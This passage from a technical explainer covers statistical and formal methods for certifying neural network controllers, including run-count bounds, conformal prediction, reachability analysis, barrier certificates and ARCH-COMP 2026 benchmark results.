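| 3 | 1,001 | 10,042 |

The minimum number of runs is roughly ln(1/δ) / (1 − τ). Shrinking the permitted failure rate, 1 − τ, tenfold therefore takes ten times as many runs, while shrinking the error rate, δ, tenfold adds only about 230 runs at τ = 0.99. At that τ, an error rate of one in a million takes 1,375 runs. When the permitted failure rate is a millionth or less, certification takes millions of runs, and engineers turn to other methods.

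A test of 459 runs without a failure is weak evidence against failures much rarer than 1 percent. If a failure has probability 0.001 per run, the chance that it never occurs in 459 runs is 0.999⁴⁵⁹, or about 63 percent.

A controller that fails in 0.1 percent of runs has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, yet it has only a 63 percent chance of passing the 459-run test. Failing that test therefore does not show that a controller is unsafe. With 1,001 runs and up to three failures allowed, the same controller's chance of passing rises to 98 percent, while a controller that fails in more than 1 percent of runs still has at most a 1 percent chance. The extra runs mostly make a good controller less likely to fail the test by chance.

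### Why the size of the system does not matter

The formula does not include the number of states or the number of weights in the network. The rule uses only the list of costs, so a system with four uncertain quantities needs as many runs as one with four thousand, though the time per run may differ. For the cruise controller, 459 runs of 5 seconds add up to 38 minutes of driving, and 4,603 runs to about six and a half hours. Engineers can do the runs in parallel.

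The system can also be a black box. Vincent and colleagues give several examples: robots that make and break contact with objects, soft robots, aerodynamic simulations, and simulators that are themselves neural networks. Equations for such systems are often unavailable or too awkward to use in a proof. The "simulator" can even be a physical robot that repeats the same task.

The rule requires the runs to be independent and to come from the distribution in the claim. If they come from a simulator, it has to reproduce the real randomness exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the match is never exact, and they derive wider bounds that tolerate a stated amount of distribution shift.

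### Counting failures with the Clopper–Pearson bound

Sometimes the only record of a run is whether it succeeded. Engineers can then use a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is

the largest q for which Bin(k; n, q) ≥ δ

The bound is the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is still at least δ. With δ = 0.01, two failures in 1,000 runs give a bound of 0.84 percent, and three give 1.001 percent. The first result supports a claim at τ = 0.99, and the second falls just short.

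These verdicts match those of the order-statistic rule because, as Vincent and colleagues show, their VaR bound reduces to Clopper and Pearson's when applied to costs of 0 and 1. Recording the full cost still has the advantage of giving the margin. In the 1,000-run example, the third-highest cost shows that the controller passed with 0.7 m to spare, which can't be learned from the failure count.

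Many familiar intervals for a proportion do not guarantee their stated confidence. Vincent and colleagues include the Wald interval in this group. It takes the observed proportion plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. After 50 successes in 50 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval for the failure rate contains only zero.

### From tolerance limits to the scenario approach

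The idea predates learned controllers. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how many items a manufacturer must measure so that the range between the smallest and largest measurements covers a stated share of all production, whatever the distribution. Vincent and colleagues trace their form of the bound to a 1945 paper by Henry Scheffé and John Tukey, and remark that many practitioners seem not to know it and publish looser bounds as new.

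Roberto Tempo, Er-Wei Bai and Fabrizio Dabbene brought the sample-size formula into control engineering in the 1990s. Engineers at the time often measured robustness by computing the worst performance over all values of a system's uncertain parameters, which could take impractically long. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene instead drew parameter values at random and showed that, with ln δ / ln τ samples, at most a share 1 − τ of the parameter values give worse performance than the worst sample, with confidence 1 − δ.

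Akella and colleagues arrive at the same formula through optimisation. They look for the smallest number ζ that is at least as large as the cost of every possible run. This problem has infinitely many constraints, one per possible run. The scenario approach keeps only the constraints from N sampled runs, and the solution is then simply the highest cost in the sample. A theorem that Campi and Garatti published in 2008 limits the probability V that a new run violates the solution:

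Pr[V > ε] ≤ the sum, over i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, and d is the number of unknowns. The only unknown is ζ, so d = 1 and the right-hand side is (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 1 − τ, this is the τⁿ from the previous derivation. The scenario bound is the special case k = n of the rule by Vincent and colleagues.

The theorem also covers convex design problems, in which an engineer adjusts d numbers to satisfy all the sampled constraints, provided that each sampled problem has exactly one solution. The required sample size grows with d. When d = 4 and both ε and the error rate are 0.01, it is 1,001. A test that allows three failures requires the same number because both calculations use the same binomial sum. Checking a finished controller requires fewer samples because only one number is unknown.

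### Do the bounds hold in experiments?

The three-robot trial by Akella and colleagues required 496 runs, and they carried out 500. They then simulated another 20,000 runs, of which 0.13 percent had lower robustness than the worst of the 500. The guarantee allowed up to 2.75 percent. When they repeated the whole procedure 50 times, the share never exceeded 1.14 percent. With six robots and the same number of runs, it stayed below 1.5 percent in all 50 repetitions. The robots had hand-designed controllers, but the calculation would be the same for learned ones.

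The shares are so far below 2.75 percent because the error rate, one in a million, is very strict. On average, only one new run in 501, or about 0.2 percent, is worse than the worst of 500. The rest of the 2.75 percent allows for batches whose worst run happens to be unusually mild.

Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on three of its standard robots: Half Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer. They set τ = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, values loose enough for errors to occur often and be counted. For each robot, an optimiser had found a fixed sequence of 20 actions. They estimated the true VaR, mean, CVaR or failure probability from 10,000 runs, then computed the corresponding bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 fresh runs. For VaR, the bound is the 26th-highest of the 100 costs.

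Every bound was correct in at least the required 80 percent of the batches. The bounds on VaR and failure probability were close to the true values, while those on the mean and CVaR were fairly loose. The test used no neural networks, but this does not affect the validity of the bounds, which depend only on the costs.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the bound as a pass-or-fail test. In at least 70 percent of runs, the Ant had to keep its torso within a set range of heights the whole time. They generated 20 random action sequences and tested each one 1,000 times, with ten fresh runs per test. At δ = 0.2, a sequence passes a test if it fails at most one of the ten runs. No sequence that violated the requirement passed more than 20 percent of its tests. Tests this short also reject many good sequences. One that succeeds in 90 percent of runs would fail about a quarter of its tests.

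### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also sorts the costs and reads off one near the top, but it usually makes a different promise. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses in control. To bound the cost of the next run with probability τ, they take J(p) from n earlier runs, where

p = (n + 1) · τ, rounded up

The proof relies on symmetry. If the n old runs and the new one all come from the same distribution, the new cost is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, ties aside. It is therefore among the lowest p with probability p/(n + 1), which is at least τ. The runs only need to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged, so they need not be independent.

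For τ = 0.99, this takes 99 runs instead of 459 because the guarantee is weaker. The 99 percent is an average over both the new run and the batch of old ones, so some batches give a bound that covers more than 99 percent of future runs and others give one that covers less. With 99 runs and a continuous cost, the share covered follows a beta distribution with parameters 99 and 1. Its mean is 0.99, but the share falls below 0.99 in 37 percent of batches. An engineer who certifies a controller once and then sells a million cars has only one batch, and its bound may cover less than 99 percent of future runs.

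With 1,000 runs, the conformal rule uses the tenth-highest cost, while the percentile guarantee at 99 percent confidence requires the third-highest. In the invented cruise control results, the tenth-highest cost is below −1.9, so the conformal bound looks better, but only because its guarantee is weaker.

A stricter variant of conformal prediction limits the share of bad batches to δ, which makes its guarantee identical to the percentile guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues give a simple version that raises the quantile level from τ to τ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). At τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the raised level stays below 1 only with more than 23,000 runs. The binomial rule gives the same guarantee with 459 runs because it uses the exact distribution of the count instead of a general inequality. Vincent and colleagues adapted their proof from a result in conformal prediction.

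### Bounds on the mean and CVaR

A bound on the mean or CVaR, unlike a bound on VaR, requires a known upper limit on the loss, because test runs can miss a rare but enormous loss. For example, a loss of size M that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring on each run adds about M/100,000 to the mean, but there is a 99 percent chance that it won't occur in 1,000 runs.

*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) derives a simple bound on the mean cost when the cost has a ceiling. If at least 99 percent of runs have a cost no higher than the highest observed, and the rest have a cost no higher than the ceiling, the mean is at most 0.99 times the highest observed cost plus 0.01 times the ceiling. In the cruise control example, the gap cannot fall below zero, so if the car cannot exceed 35 m/s, the cost cannot exceed 59. With −1.8 as the highest of 459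 observed costs, the mean is at most −1.2 with 99 percent confidence.

Vincent and colleagues make fuller use of the data. They begin with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution can lie from the true one at all costs simultaneously. With confidence 1 − δ, the observed share of runs below any cost overstates the true share by at most

g = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

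To bound the mean, they replace the lowest share g of the observed costs with the ceiling and take the average. With 1,000 cruise control runs and δ = 0.01, g is 0.048, so the ceiling of 59 m replaces the 48 lowest costs and contributes 2.8 m to the average. CVaR averages only the worst 1 − τ of the distribution, but the ceiling still takes up a share g of the whole distribution. At τ = 0.99, until n reaches 23,026, the ceiling fills the entire tail and the bound equals the ceiling. Even with 100,000 runs, the ceiling fills 48 percent of the tail.

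Engineers can create a ceiling by clipping the cost, for example by recording every cost above 60 as 60. The bound then applies only to the clipped cost. In a system where some failures are far worse than others, clipping removes information about how severe the worst failures are, which is what made CVaR attractive.

### Tests on physical robots

Real runs take time and supervision, and *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) notes that robotics researchers commonly evaluate a policy with fewer than 50 runs. Even 50 successes in 50 runs show only that the success rate is at least 94 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because a policy with a 94 percent success rate would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 50.

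They tested a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The table had been otherwise empty during training. They added objects to it and carried out 50 runs in each of two settings:

| Objects added to the table | Successes | Lower bound on success rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Including another red object | 4 of 50 | 3.5% |
| None of them red | 38 of 50 | 64.1% |

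If the task required 60 percent success, only the second result would be good enough. Because the sample is small, the 64.1 percent that the data support in the second setting is well below the observed rate of 76 percent.

The researchers calculated these figures with a variant of the Clopper–Pearson bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the confidence exactly 95 percent instead of at least 95 percent, and brings the bound closer to the true rate on average. However, two analysts with the same data can report slightly different bounds.

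They also checked the method on five simulated tasks, where they could measure the true success rate with 1,000 runs. For each task they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 runs, and between 90 and 97 percent of the bounds were correct, reasonably close to the intended 95. They had changed the colours of objects or surroundings after training, which greatly reduced success in two tasks and had little effect in the other three, with no obvious pattern. A bound from one setting therefore could not be used to predict performance in another.

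The same approach can compare two controllers. The researchers used published results from three settings to compare two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1. They calculated a lower bound on RT-2's success rate and an upper bound on VC-1's, each at 97.5 percent confidence, so that both bounds hold with at least 95 percent probability. RT-2's lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound in all three settings, which is enough to conclude that RT-2 was the better policy in each.

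### Choosing the best of several controllers

Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical controllers, each with its own batch of test runs. The bounds differ only by luck, so an engineer who chooses the controller with the lowest bound is choosing the luckiest batch. The lowest bound is correct only if all 100 are. If each is correct with 99 percent probability, the probability that all are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

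For m candidates with separate batches, the remedy is to compute each bound with a smaller error rate:

δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

With 20 candidates and δ = 0.01, δ′ is about 0.0005. At τ = 0.99, each candidate then needs at least 756 runs instead of 459. If the engineer tests all candidates under the same sampled conditions, the batches are no longer independent and δ′ has to be δ/m, which is slightly smaller.

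Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom. They prepared 20 plans, each 100 time steps long, for turning an egg-shaped object to a target position. The egg's density and friction varied at random. In each trial, they ran every plan 30 times, bounded its VaR at τ = 0.7 and chose the plan with the lowest bound. They wanted this bound to be correct in at least 80 percent of trials. Over 500 trials, only the corrected bound met that target. The correction changes each bound modestly, from the seventh-highest of the 30 costs to the fourth-highest.

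They also point out that Cleaveland and colleagues omit this step when they use test runs to find the least risky of several neural networks for a small race car and for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The comparison can still be a sensible way to choose a network, but the risk bound for the chosen network does not hold with the stated confidence.

Another remedy is to choose a candidate with one batch of runs and certify it with another. Only the chosen candidate is tested in the second batch, so no correction is needed and 459 new runs are enough. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) use this split for image classifiers in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. They use one batch of noisy copies of an image to select the label and a second batch to compute the Clopper–Pearson bounds. With 20 candidates, the split takes far fewer runs than testing each candidate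 756 times, as long as a rough comparison is enough to find a good one.

The problem extends to any setting tuned by its test score, such as a speed limit or the confidence level at which the controller hands over to a backup. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, test the hypothesis that the risk is too high for each candidate setting. Their method returns the settings for which it rejects this hypothesis, and it limits the probability that any of them is unsafe. The engineer can then choose any of these settings, such as the one that wastes the least fuel.

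### Retesting until the controller passes

A controller that fails in slightly more than 1 percent of runs has just under a 1 percent chance of passing the 459-run test. If its makers repeat the test with fresh runs each time it fails, its chance of passing at least once is about 9.5 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after 100. If the certificate includes only the last attempt, readers can't tell that earlier attempts failed.

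Making small repairs between attempts does not solve the problem, because each repaired version is a new controller with its own chance of passing by luck, and these chances add up. Reusing the old 459 conditions is worse, because the engineers have by then adjusted the controller to them.

One solution is to divide δ among the attempts in advance. The first attempt could use an error rate of 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on, halving each time, so the total never exceeds 0.01. At τ = 0.99, the first attempt would need at least 528 runs and the second 597.

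Another option is a test that remains valid however often someone looks at the results. Farzaneh and Simeone describe such tests as bets against the claim that the controller is unsafe. For example, a bettor could start with a stake of 1 and bet half of the current stake on the success of each run, at odds that would be fair if the controller succeeded exactly 99 percent of the time. A success multiplies the stake by about 1.005, and a failure halves it. If the true success rate is 99 percent or less, the bettor cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. The controller therefore passes once the stake reaches 100. This takes 915 runs without failures, and each failure adds about 138. Betting the whole stake each time would take only 459 runs, but a single failure would lose everything. The flexible test is slower for a flawless controller, but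 engineers can stop or continue at any time.

Choosing τ after seeing the costs is a related mistake. An engineer who tries 0.999, then 0.995, then 0.99 and reports the first that passes has three chances to pass by luck. The DKW inequality holds for all values of τ at once, so it allows τ to be chosen afterward, but it requires at least 23,026 runs to certify τ = 0.99 at 99 percent confidence.

### Dependent and discarded runs

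Suppose a test team drives ten runs on each road surface before moving to the next, and the controller always fails on a surface that makes up 1 percent of all conditions. The 459 runs then include only 46 independent draws of the surface, so the chance of missing the bad surface is 0.99⁴⁶, or about 63 percent, instead of the 1 percent given by the formula for independent runs. The team can correct this by drawing a new surface for every run. It can also treat each group of ten as one run and score it by its worst cost, but the guarantee then applies to groups.

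Test runs can also depend on each other without the tester noticing. Over a day of hardware tests, batteries drain, motors warm up and daylight fades. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues took steps to limit changes in conditions over time in their hardware tests. In simulation, a program that resets its random number generator to the same seed before each run produces the same run 459 times.

Discarding test runs changes the claim that the remaining runs support. Khilji and colleagues describe a classifier that throws away nine out of ten noisy inputs. A label that wins 90 percent of the remaining votes has won only 9 percent of all votes, and the usual robustness calculation requires the 9 percent figure. Similarly, when engineers delete runs because the simulator crashed or the starting position looked unrealistic, their bound applies only to the kind of run they keep. The simulator may well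 be more likely to crash when the car is doing something extreme. A safe rule is to count every discarded run as a failure.

### Reading confidence as safety

The 99 percent confidence is a property of the test and doesn't give the probability that a particular certificate is right. If a company submits 1,000 controllers that all fail in slightly more than 1 percent of runs, about ten will pass, and all ten certificates will be wrong. If all 1,000 controllers are excellent, every certificate will be right, even though the test's confidence is still 99 percent.

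High confidence can also make a modest claim look stronger than it is. After 4,603 runs without a failure, a manufacturer could advertise a guarantee at τ = 0.999 with 99 percent confidence, or one at τ = 0.99 with an error rate δ of about 8 × 10⁻²¹. The second guarantee is almost certain to be correct, but it only limits the car to breaking the safe gap in no more than one run out of a hundred.

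## Proving a bound for every case in a set

A percentile test, however many runs it includes, leaves out almost all the starting states in even a narrow range. A worst-case proof has to cover every one of them, so verifiers calculate with sets of states instead of single runs. The main method is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the closed loop can enter and checks that set for unsafe states.

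### Reachability analysis step by step

For the cruise controller, the calculation goes like this:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, here a box with one side for each position and speed in the benchmark's table.
2. Bound the network's output, by finding two numbers that the acceleration command stays between for every state in the box.
3. Push the set through the dynamics for one control period of 0.1 seconds. The result must contain every state the cars can pass through, from any start in the box and under any command within the bounds.
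4. Check that the gap is long enough in every state of the resulting set.
5. Take the states at the end of the period as the new starting set and repeat, 50 times in all for 5 seconds.

The exact sets soon become complicated, so the tool replaces each one with a simpler shape that contains it, called an over-approximation. This can only make a set too large, so the tool cannot miss an unsafe state, provided that its equations are right and it rounds its arithmetic outwards.

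A box takes the least computation of any shape but often fits badly. Of the four tools in the 2026 competition, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the motion of the physical system with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval for the remaining error. immrax uses boxes for some problems and many-sided polytopes for others.

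The tool can also work backward from the unsafe set, calculating which states might lead there and checking that none of them is a starting state. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that researchers have studied this direction much less because it requires propagating sets through the network in reverse. Their method combines forward and backward analysis.

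### A controller small enough to check by hand

Consider a controller with one input and two neurons:

u = −relu(x) + relu(−x)

Here relu(y) is y when y is positive and 0 otherwise. The system is x′ = x + 0.5u, where x′ is the next state, and x starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. Algebra shows that u is always −x, so the next state is 0.5x and the true next set is [−0.5, 0.5]. A network with hundreds of neurons can't be simplified this way, so a verifier bounds the pieces one at a time.

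With plain intervals, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. The output u therefore lies between −1 and 1, and x′ lies between −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This set is three times as wide as the true one because interval arithmetic loses the connection between the state and the action. Reaching −1.5 would require x = −1 and u = −1 at the same time, but at x = −1 the controller returns u = 1.

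The error also compounds. Each further step makes the computed set 1.5 times as wide, so after ten steps it is about [−57.7, 57.7], while the true set has shrunk to about [−0.001, 0.001].

Splitting the starting set at 0 gives a tighter bound. If x is in [0, 1], then relu(−x) is exactly 0, so u is in [−1, 0] and x′ is in [−0.5, 1]. By symmetry, the other half gives x′ in [−1, 0.5]. Together they give [−1, 1], which is still twice as wide as the true set but is enough to prove that a run starting in [−1, 1] never leaves it, because every state in that interval leads to another state in it.

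Smaller pieces give tighter results. With 20 equal pieces, plain intervals give [−0.55, 0.55].

### Linear bounds and splitting

Linear bounds keep some of the connection that intervals lose. Instead of trapping a neuron's output between two numbers, the verifier traps it between two straight lines that depend on the input. If the input y ranges from a negative number a to a positive number b, then

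α·y ≤ relu(y) ≤ b·(y − a)/(b − a), for any α from 0 to 1

If y cannot change sign, relu is a straight line and both bounds are exact. This holds on each half of the example. For x in [0, 1], relu(x) = x and relu(−x) = 0, so u = −x, x′ = 0.5x and the next set is [0, 0.5]. The other half gives [−0.5, 0], and the union of the two, [−0.5, 0.5], is exactly the true set.

Without splitting, the result depends on the slope α. Choosing α = 0 for both neurons gives [−1, 1], α = 0.5 gives [−0.75, 0.75], and α = 1 happens to give the exact answer. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for neural networks, searches for good slopes, which is where the α in its name comes from.

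For a deeper network, α,β-CROWN works backward from the output, substituting in each layer's linear bounds until only the network's inputs remain. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about as long as calculating a gradient, the basic operation of training. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

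When the bounds on a box are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds each half separately. This procedure is called branch and bound. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. It is usually better to cut the side with the largest product of length and slope in the linear bound, because shortening that side is likely to tighten the bounds most.

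### Verified, falsified and unknown

Suppose the two-neuron controller must keep the next state within [−1, 1]. Splitting at 0 proves that it does, so the result is "verified". If the requirement were [−0.4, 0.4], the single start x = 1 would lead to 0.5, so the result would be "falsified". With plain intervals, the result is "unknown" for both requirements, because the computed set reaches outside both ranges but this doesn't show that any real run does.

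A tool normally looks for a failure first, since one failing run makes a proof impossible. α,β-CROWN tries many starting points and moves each in the direction that brings it closest to a violation. If it finds no violation, it computes bounds on the whole box, and it splits the box only if those bounds are inconclusive. It returns "unknown" if time runs out. CORA looks for failures by simulating random runs. Because simulation is approximate, it repeats any failing run with reachability analysis to confirm the failure.

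An "unknown" result may depend more on the method than on the controller. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown" for the "less robust" double-pendulum controller, but CROWN-Reach verified the same controller after dividing the starting set into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach did so with 72.

A search that finds no violations does not prove that a controller is safe. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, studied a simulated rover that steers around obstacles with an uncertain estimate of its own position. For one controller, they ran 10,000 simulations with random estimation errors from each starting state on a grid. The results had settled after about a tenth of these runs, yet they missed many states from which the worst sequence of errors leads to a collision. Random errors tend to cancel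 out, while the worst sequence pushes the rover the same way at every step.

### How over-approximation error accumulates

A tool that wraps every set in a box passes the unused corners on to the next step, where they grow along with the real states. Lin and colleagues measured this wrapping effect by comparing NNV, a verifier that propagates sets, with their own grid-based method. Both had to find all the states from which a rover with a neural controller might hit an obstacle, given bounded errors in its estimate of position and heading:

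| Time horizon | Grid-based method | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

The figures are volumes in square metres times radians, since a state consists of two coordinates and a heading. At 2.5 seconds, NNV rejects about three times as many states as the other method. Most of the states NNV rejects are safe, but it cannot prove that they are. Lin and colleagues set NNV to wrap its sets in a box at every step, so the ratios apply to that configuration and not to set-based tools in general.

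Frequent control updates add to the problem, because each one requires a new approximation. The competition's cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds in a 10-second run, or 500 times. CORA verified it only after shrinking each side of the box of starting states to 40 percent of its length, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume.

### Why exact verification is hard

A relu neuron follows one straight line when its input is negative and another when it is positive. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding its worst output is easy. However, the cruise controller's 100 neurons allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of signs, or about 10³⁰, if they are all relu neurons. Many patterns cannot occur, and a good verifier discards large groups of them at once, but no known method does this efficiently for every network.

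Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-complete problems, which include many in scheduling and routing, quickly in every case. The result describes the hardest cases, so a tool may still verify a particular network in seconds.

It also concerns a single use of the network, whereas the closed loop uses the network again at every control step. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing the exact reachable set is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, meaning that no algorithm, however slow, can answer every such question correctly. Practical tools avoid this problem by allowing "unknown" as an answer.

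### Why a fine grid of test runs is not enough

Another approach is to test a grid of starting states and argue that the states in between behave similarly. This requires a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the cost can change per unit of change in the starting state. If a run from one starting state meets the threshold with margin m, every starting state within distance m/L of it must meet the threshold too.

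Suppose that each starting quantity ranges from 0 to 1, that L is 10, and that every test run passes with a margin of 0.1. Measuring distance by the largest change in any one quantity, each run covers 0.01 on either side of its own start. Fifty evenly spaced values per quantity are then enough, but the grid needs every combination of them:

| Uncertain quantities | Test runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
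| 4 | 6.25 million |
| 6 | 15.6 billion |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

At a million runs per second, the last grid would take more than seven million years. The percentile test takes 459 runs in all four cases, because it doesn't have to verify the states between its samples.

A known constant may also be too large to be useful. In the two-neuron example, a change in x changes u by the same amount, so the controller's constant is 1. Adding the effects of x and 0.5u gives a constant of 1.5 for the closed loop, but the true constant is 0.5 because u moves in the opposite direction to x. The controller's constant measures only the strength of its reaction, so it loses the direction, as plain intervals do. The constants also multiply over many steps, so 1.1 per step becomes about 117 over the 50 steps of a cruise control run.

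The grid-based method of Lin and colleagues solves an equation for the lowest safety margin that the worst errors can produce from each state, which yields much tighter sets than NNV. Computation time still multiplies with each added dimension. Their main rover example used 100 points on each of four axes (two coordinates, heading and time), and bounding the network's output over this grid took about 30 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. A fifth axis with 100 points would increase that to about 50 hours, and the competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables.

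Like a uniform grid, branch and bound can need exponentially many boxes in the worst case. But it uses small boxes only where the margin is thin, so it can handle some problems for which a uniform grid would need far too many.

### Certificates without a time limit

Reachability analysis usually stops at a time limit, while a barrier certificate guarantees safety for all time. It uses a function h that is at least zero in a chosen region and negative outside it. The region must contain all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the proof must show that the closed loop never leaves it.

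For a system in continuous time, the usual condition is

dh/dt ≥ −λ·h, wherever h ≥ 0

with λ a positive constant. At the edge, where h = 0, the condition says that h cannot decrease, so the state cannot leave. Further inside, h may fall, but only in proportion to what is left of it. The condition concerns only the direction of motion at each state. It makes no reference to elapsed time, so the guarantee doesn't expire.

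In the two-neuron example, h(x) = 1 − x² is a barrier function for the region [−1, 1]. The example uses discrete time steps, so it is enough that if h is at or above zero at one step, it is also at or above zero at the next. Because x′ = 0.5x, the new value of h is 1 − 0.25x², which is at least 0.75 for every x in the region.

A Lyapunov certificate also proves that the system settles at the target state. It uses a function V, similar to stored energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and shows that V keeps falling. In the example, V(x) = x² works because it falls from x² to 0.25x² in one step, a drop of 75 percent, so the state approaches zero from any starting point.

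Certificates can also allow for disturbances. Adding a gust w at each step changes the example to x′ = 0.5x + w. If w stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the next state lies in [−1, 1] whenever the current one does. A gust of 0.6 at x = 1 would break the guarantee by moving the state to 1.1.

Reachability analysis can sometimes give a guarantee for all time too. If the set computed for one step lies inside the set from the step before, all later states stay inside that earlier set. Kresse and colleagues use this test to certify some controllers, and the split at 0 in the two-neuron example works for the same reason.

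### What α,β-CROWN checks in a certificate

For a real controller, engineers usually have to guess the certificate or train a second neural network to serve as one. A trained certificate may meet its condition at every training point and still violate it elsewhere, so the verifier has to prove an inequality involving the certificate, the controller and the physics at every state in the region.

α,β-CROWN works on boxes, while the region where V lies below some level ρ generally has curved edges. Li and colleagues get around this by enclosing the region in a box B and giving the verifier a statement with two alternatives. For every x in B, one of these must hold:

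- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region and doesn't matter.
- The next state is in B, and its V is at most (1 − κ)·V(x), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If x is inside the region, the second alternative puts the next state in B with a smaller V, so the next state is also inside the region. The same argument applies to every later step. The verifier therefore only has to bound a few expressions over a box, splitting it where necessary, without following a run.

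In continuous time, the condition involves the slope of V, so α,β-CROWN extends its calculation to bound the slope too. Li and colleagues also exclude a small neighbourhood of the target state, where V is almost zero and leaves little room for approximation error. They then prove that every run starting in the larger region enters this neighbourhood and stays there, which is usually good enough in practice.

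Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, compared linear bounds with dReal, an older solver that works on the nonlinear formulas directly. For one barrier function with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took more than ten minutes. For another, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, their method took under two and a half minutes, while dReal ran out of time. They used an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card from 2016. The hardest case took 36 minutes and about three million regions, but its network also had two layers of 64 neurons, so its difficulty was not due to network size.

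Those are the sizes of the certificates, not the controllers. Some of the certificates are *control* barrier functions, which show only that at every state in the region some permitted action keeps the system safe. The learned controller might choose a different action. To guarantee that the controller is safe, engineers have to check that its own actions meet the barrier function's condition or add a filter that overrides unsafe ones.

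As with reachability analysis, failure to find a certificate doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. If engineers check the certificate's condition only at sampled states, the result is a statistical claim.

### ARCH-COMP 2026 in numbers

The competition ran all four tools on the same server, with a 64-core processor. These are CORA's results for the benchmarks whose network sizes the report by Sasaki and colleagues states in full, apart from VerticalCAS and two easier tasks:

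| Benchmark | Hidden layers × neurons | Width of the starting set | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 20 m and 1 m in position, 0.2 m/s in each speed | verified, 3.2 s |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 0.01 in each of six states | verified, 5.2 s |
| Unicycle | 1 × 500 | 0.05 in each coordinate, 0.01 in angle and speed | verified, 8.0 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 0.8 in six states, zero in the other six | verified, 33 s |
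| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 | 0.2 in each coordinate | verified, 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | 0.2 in each coordinate | verified, 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 36 m in each coordinate, 0.56 m/s in each velocity | unknown, 95 s |

Many of the starting sets are small. The unicycle proof, for example, covers a vehicle only if it starts within a square five centimetres wide, about ten metres from its goal. A proof for a whole car park would have to combine a great many such squares.

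CORA attempted 23 instances across all the benchmarks. It verified 14, including the cart-pole task with the smaller starting set, and falsified seven. The result was unknown for the other two, docking and the "less robust" double pendulum.

#### Docking and navigation

In the docking task, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set grew out of control. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the requirement, which no other benchmark in the competition has. The margin is also so thin that even a slight over-approximation would cross the limit. By the benchmark's formula, a spacecraft that starts at the nearest corner with the highest speed is moving at 0.396 m/s, and the limit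 there is 0.403 m/s.

Training greatly affected how hard the two navigation controllers were to verify, although they have the same architecture and the same task, driving around an obstacle to reach a goal. Their designers trained the first on individual states, as usual, and the second on small sets of states, so that its output would vary less across each set. CORA needed repeated splitting to verify the first and took about 180 times as long as for the second. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 boxes for the first and 25 for the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

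#### VerticalCAS

In VerticalCAS, nine small networks advise a pilot whose aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above another and descending towards it. For the next ten seconds, the vertical separation must stay above 100 feet. Each starting rate of descent is a separate problem:

| Descent at the start | Pilot picks the middle acceleration | Pilot picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
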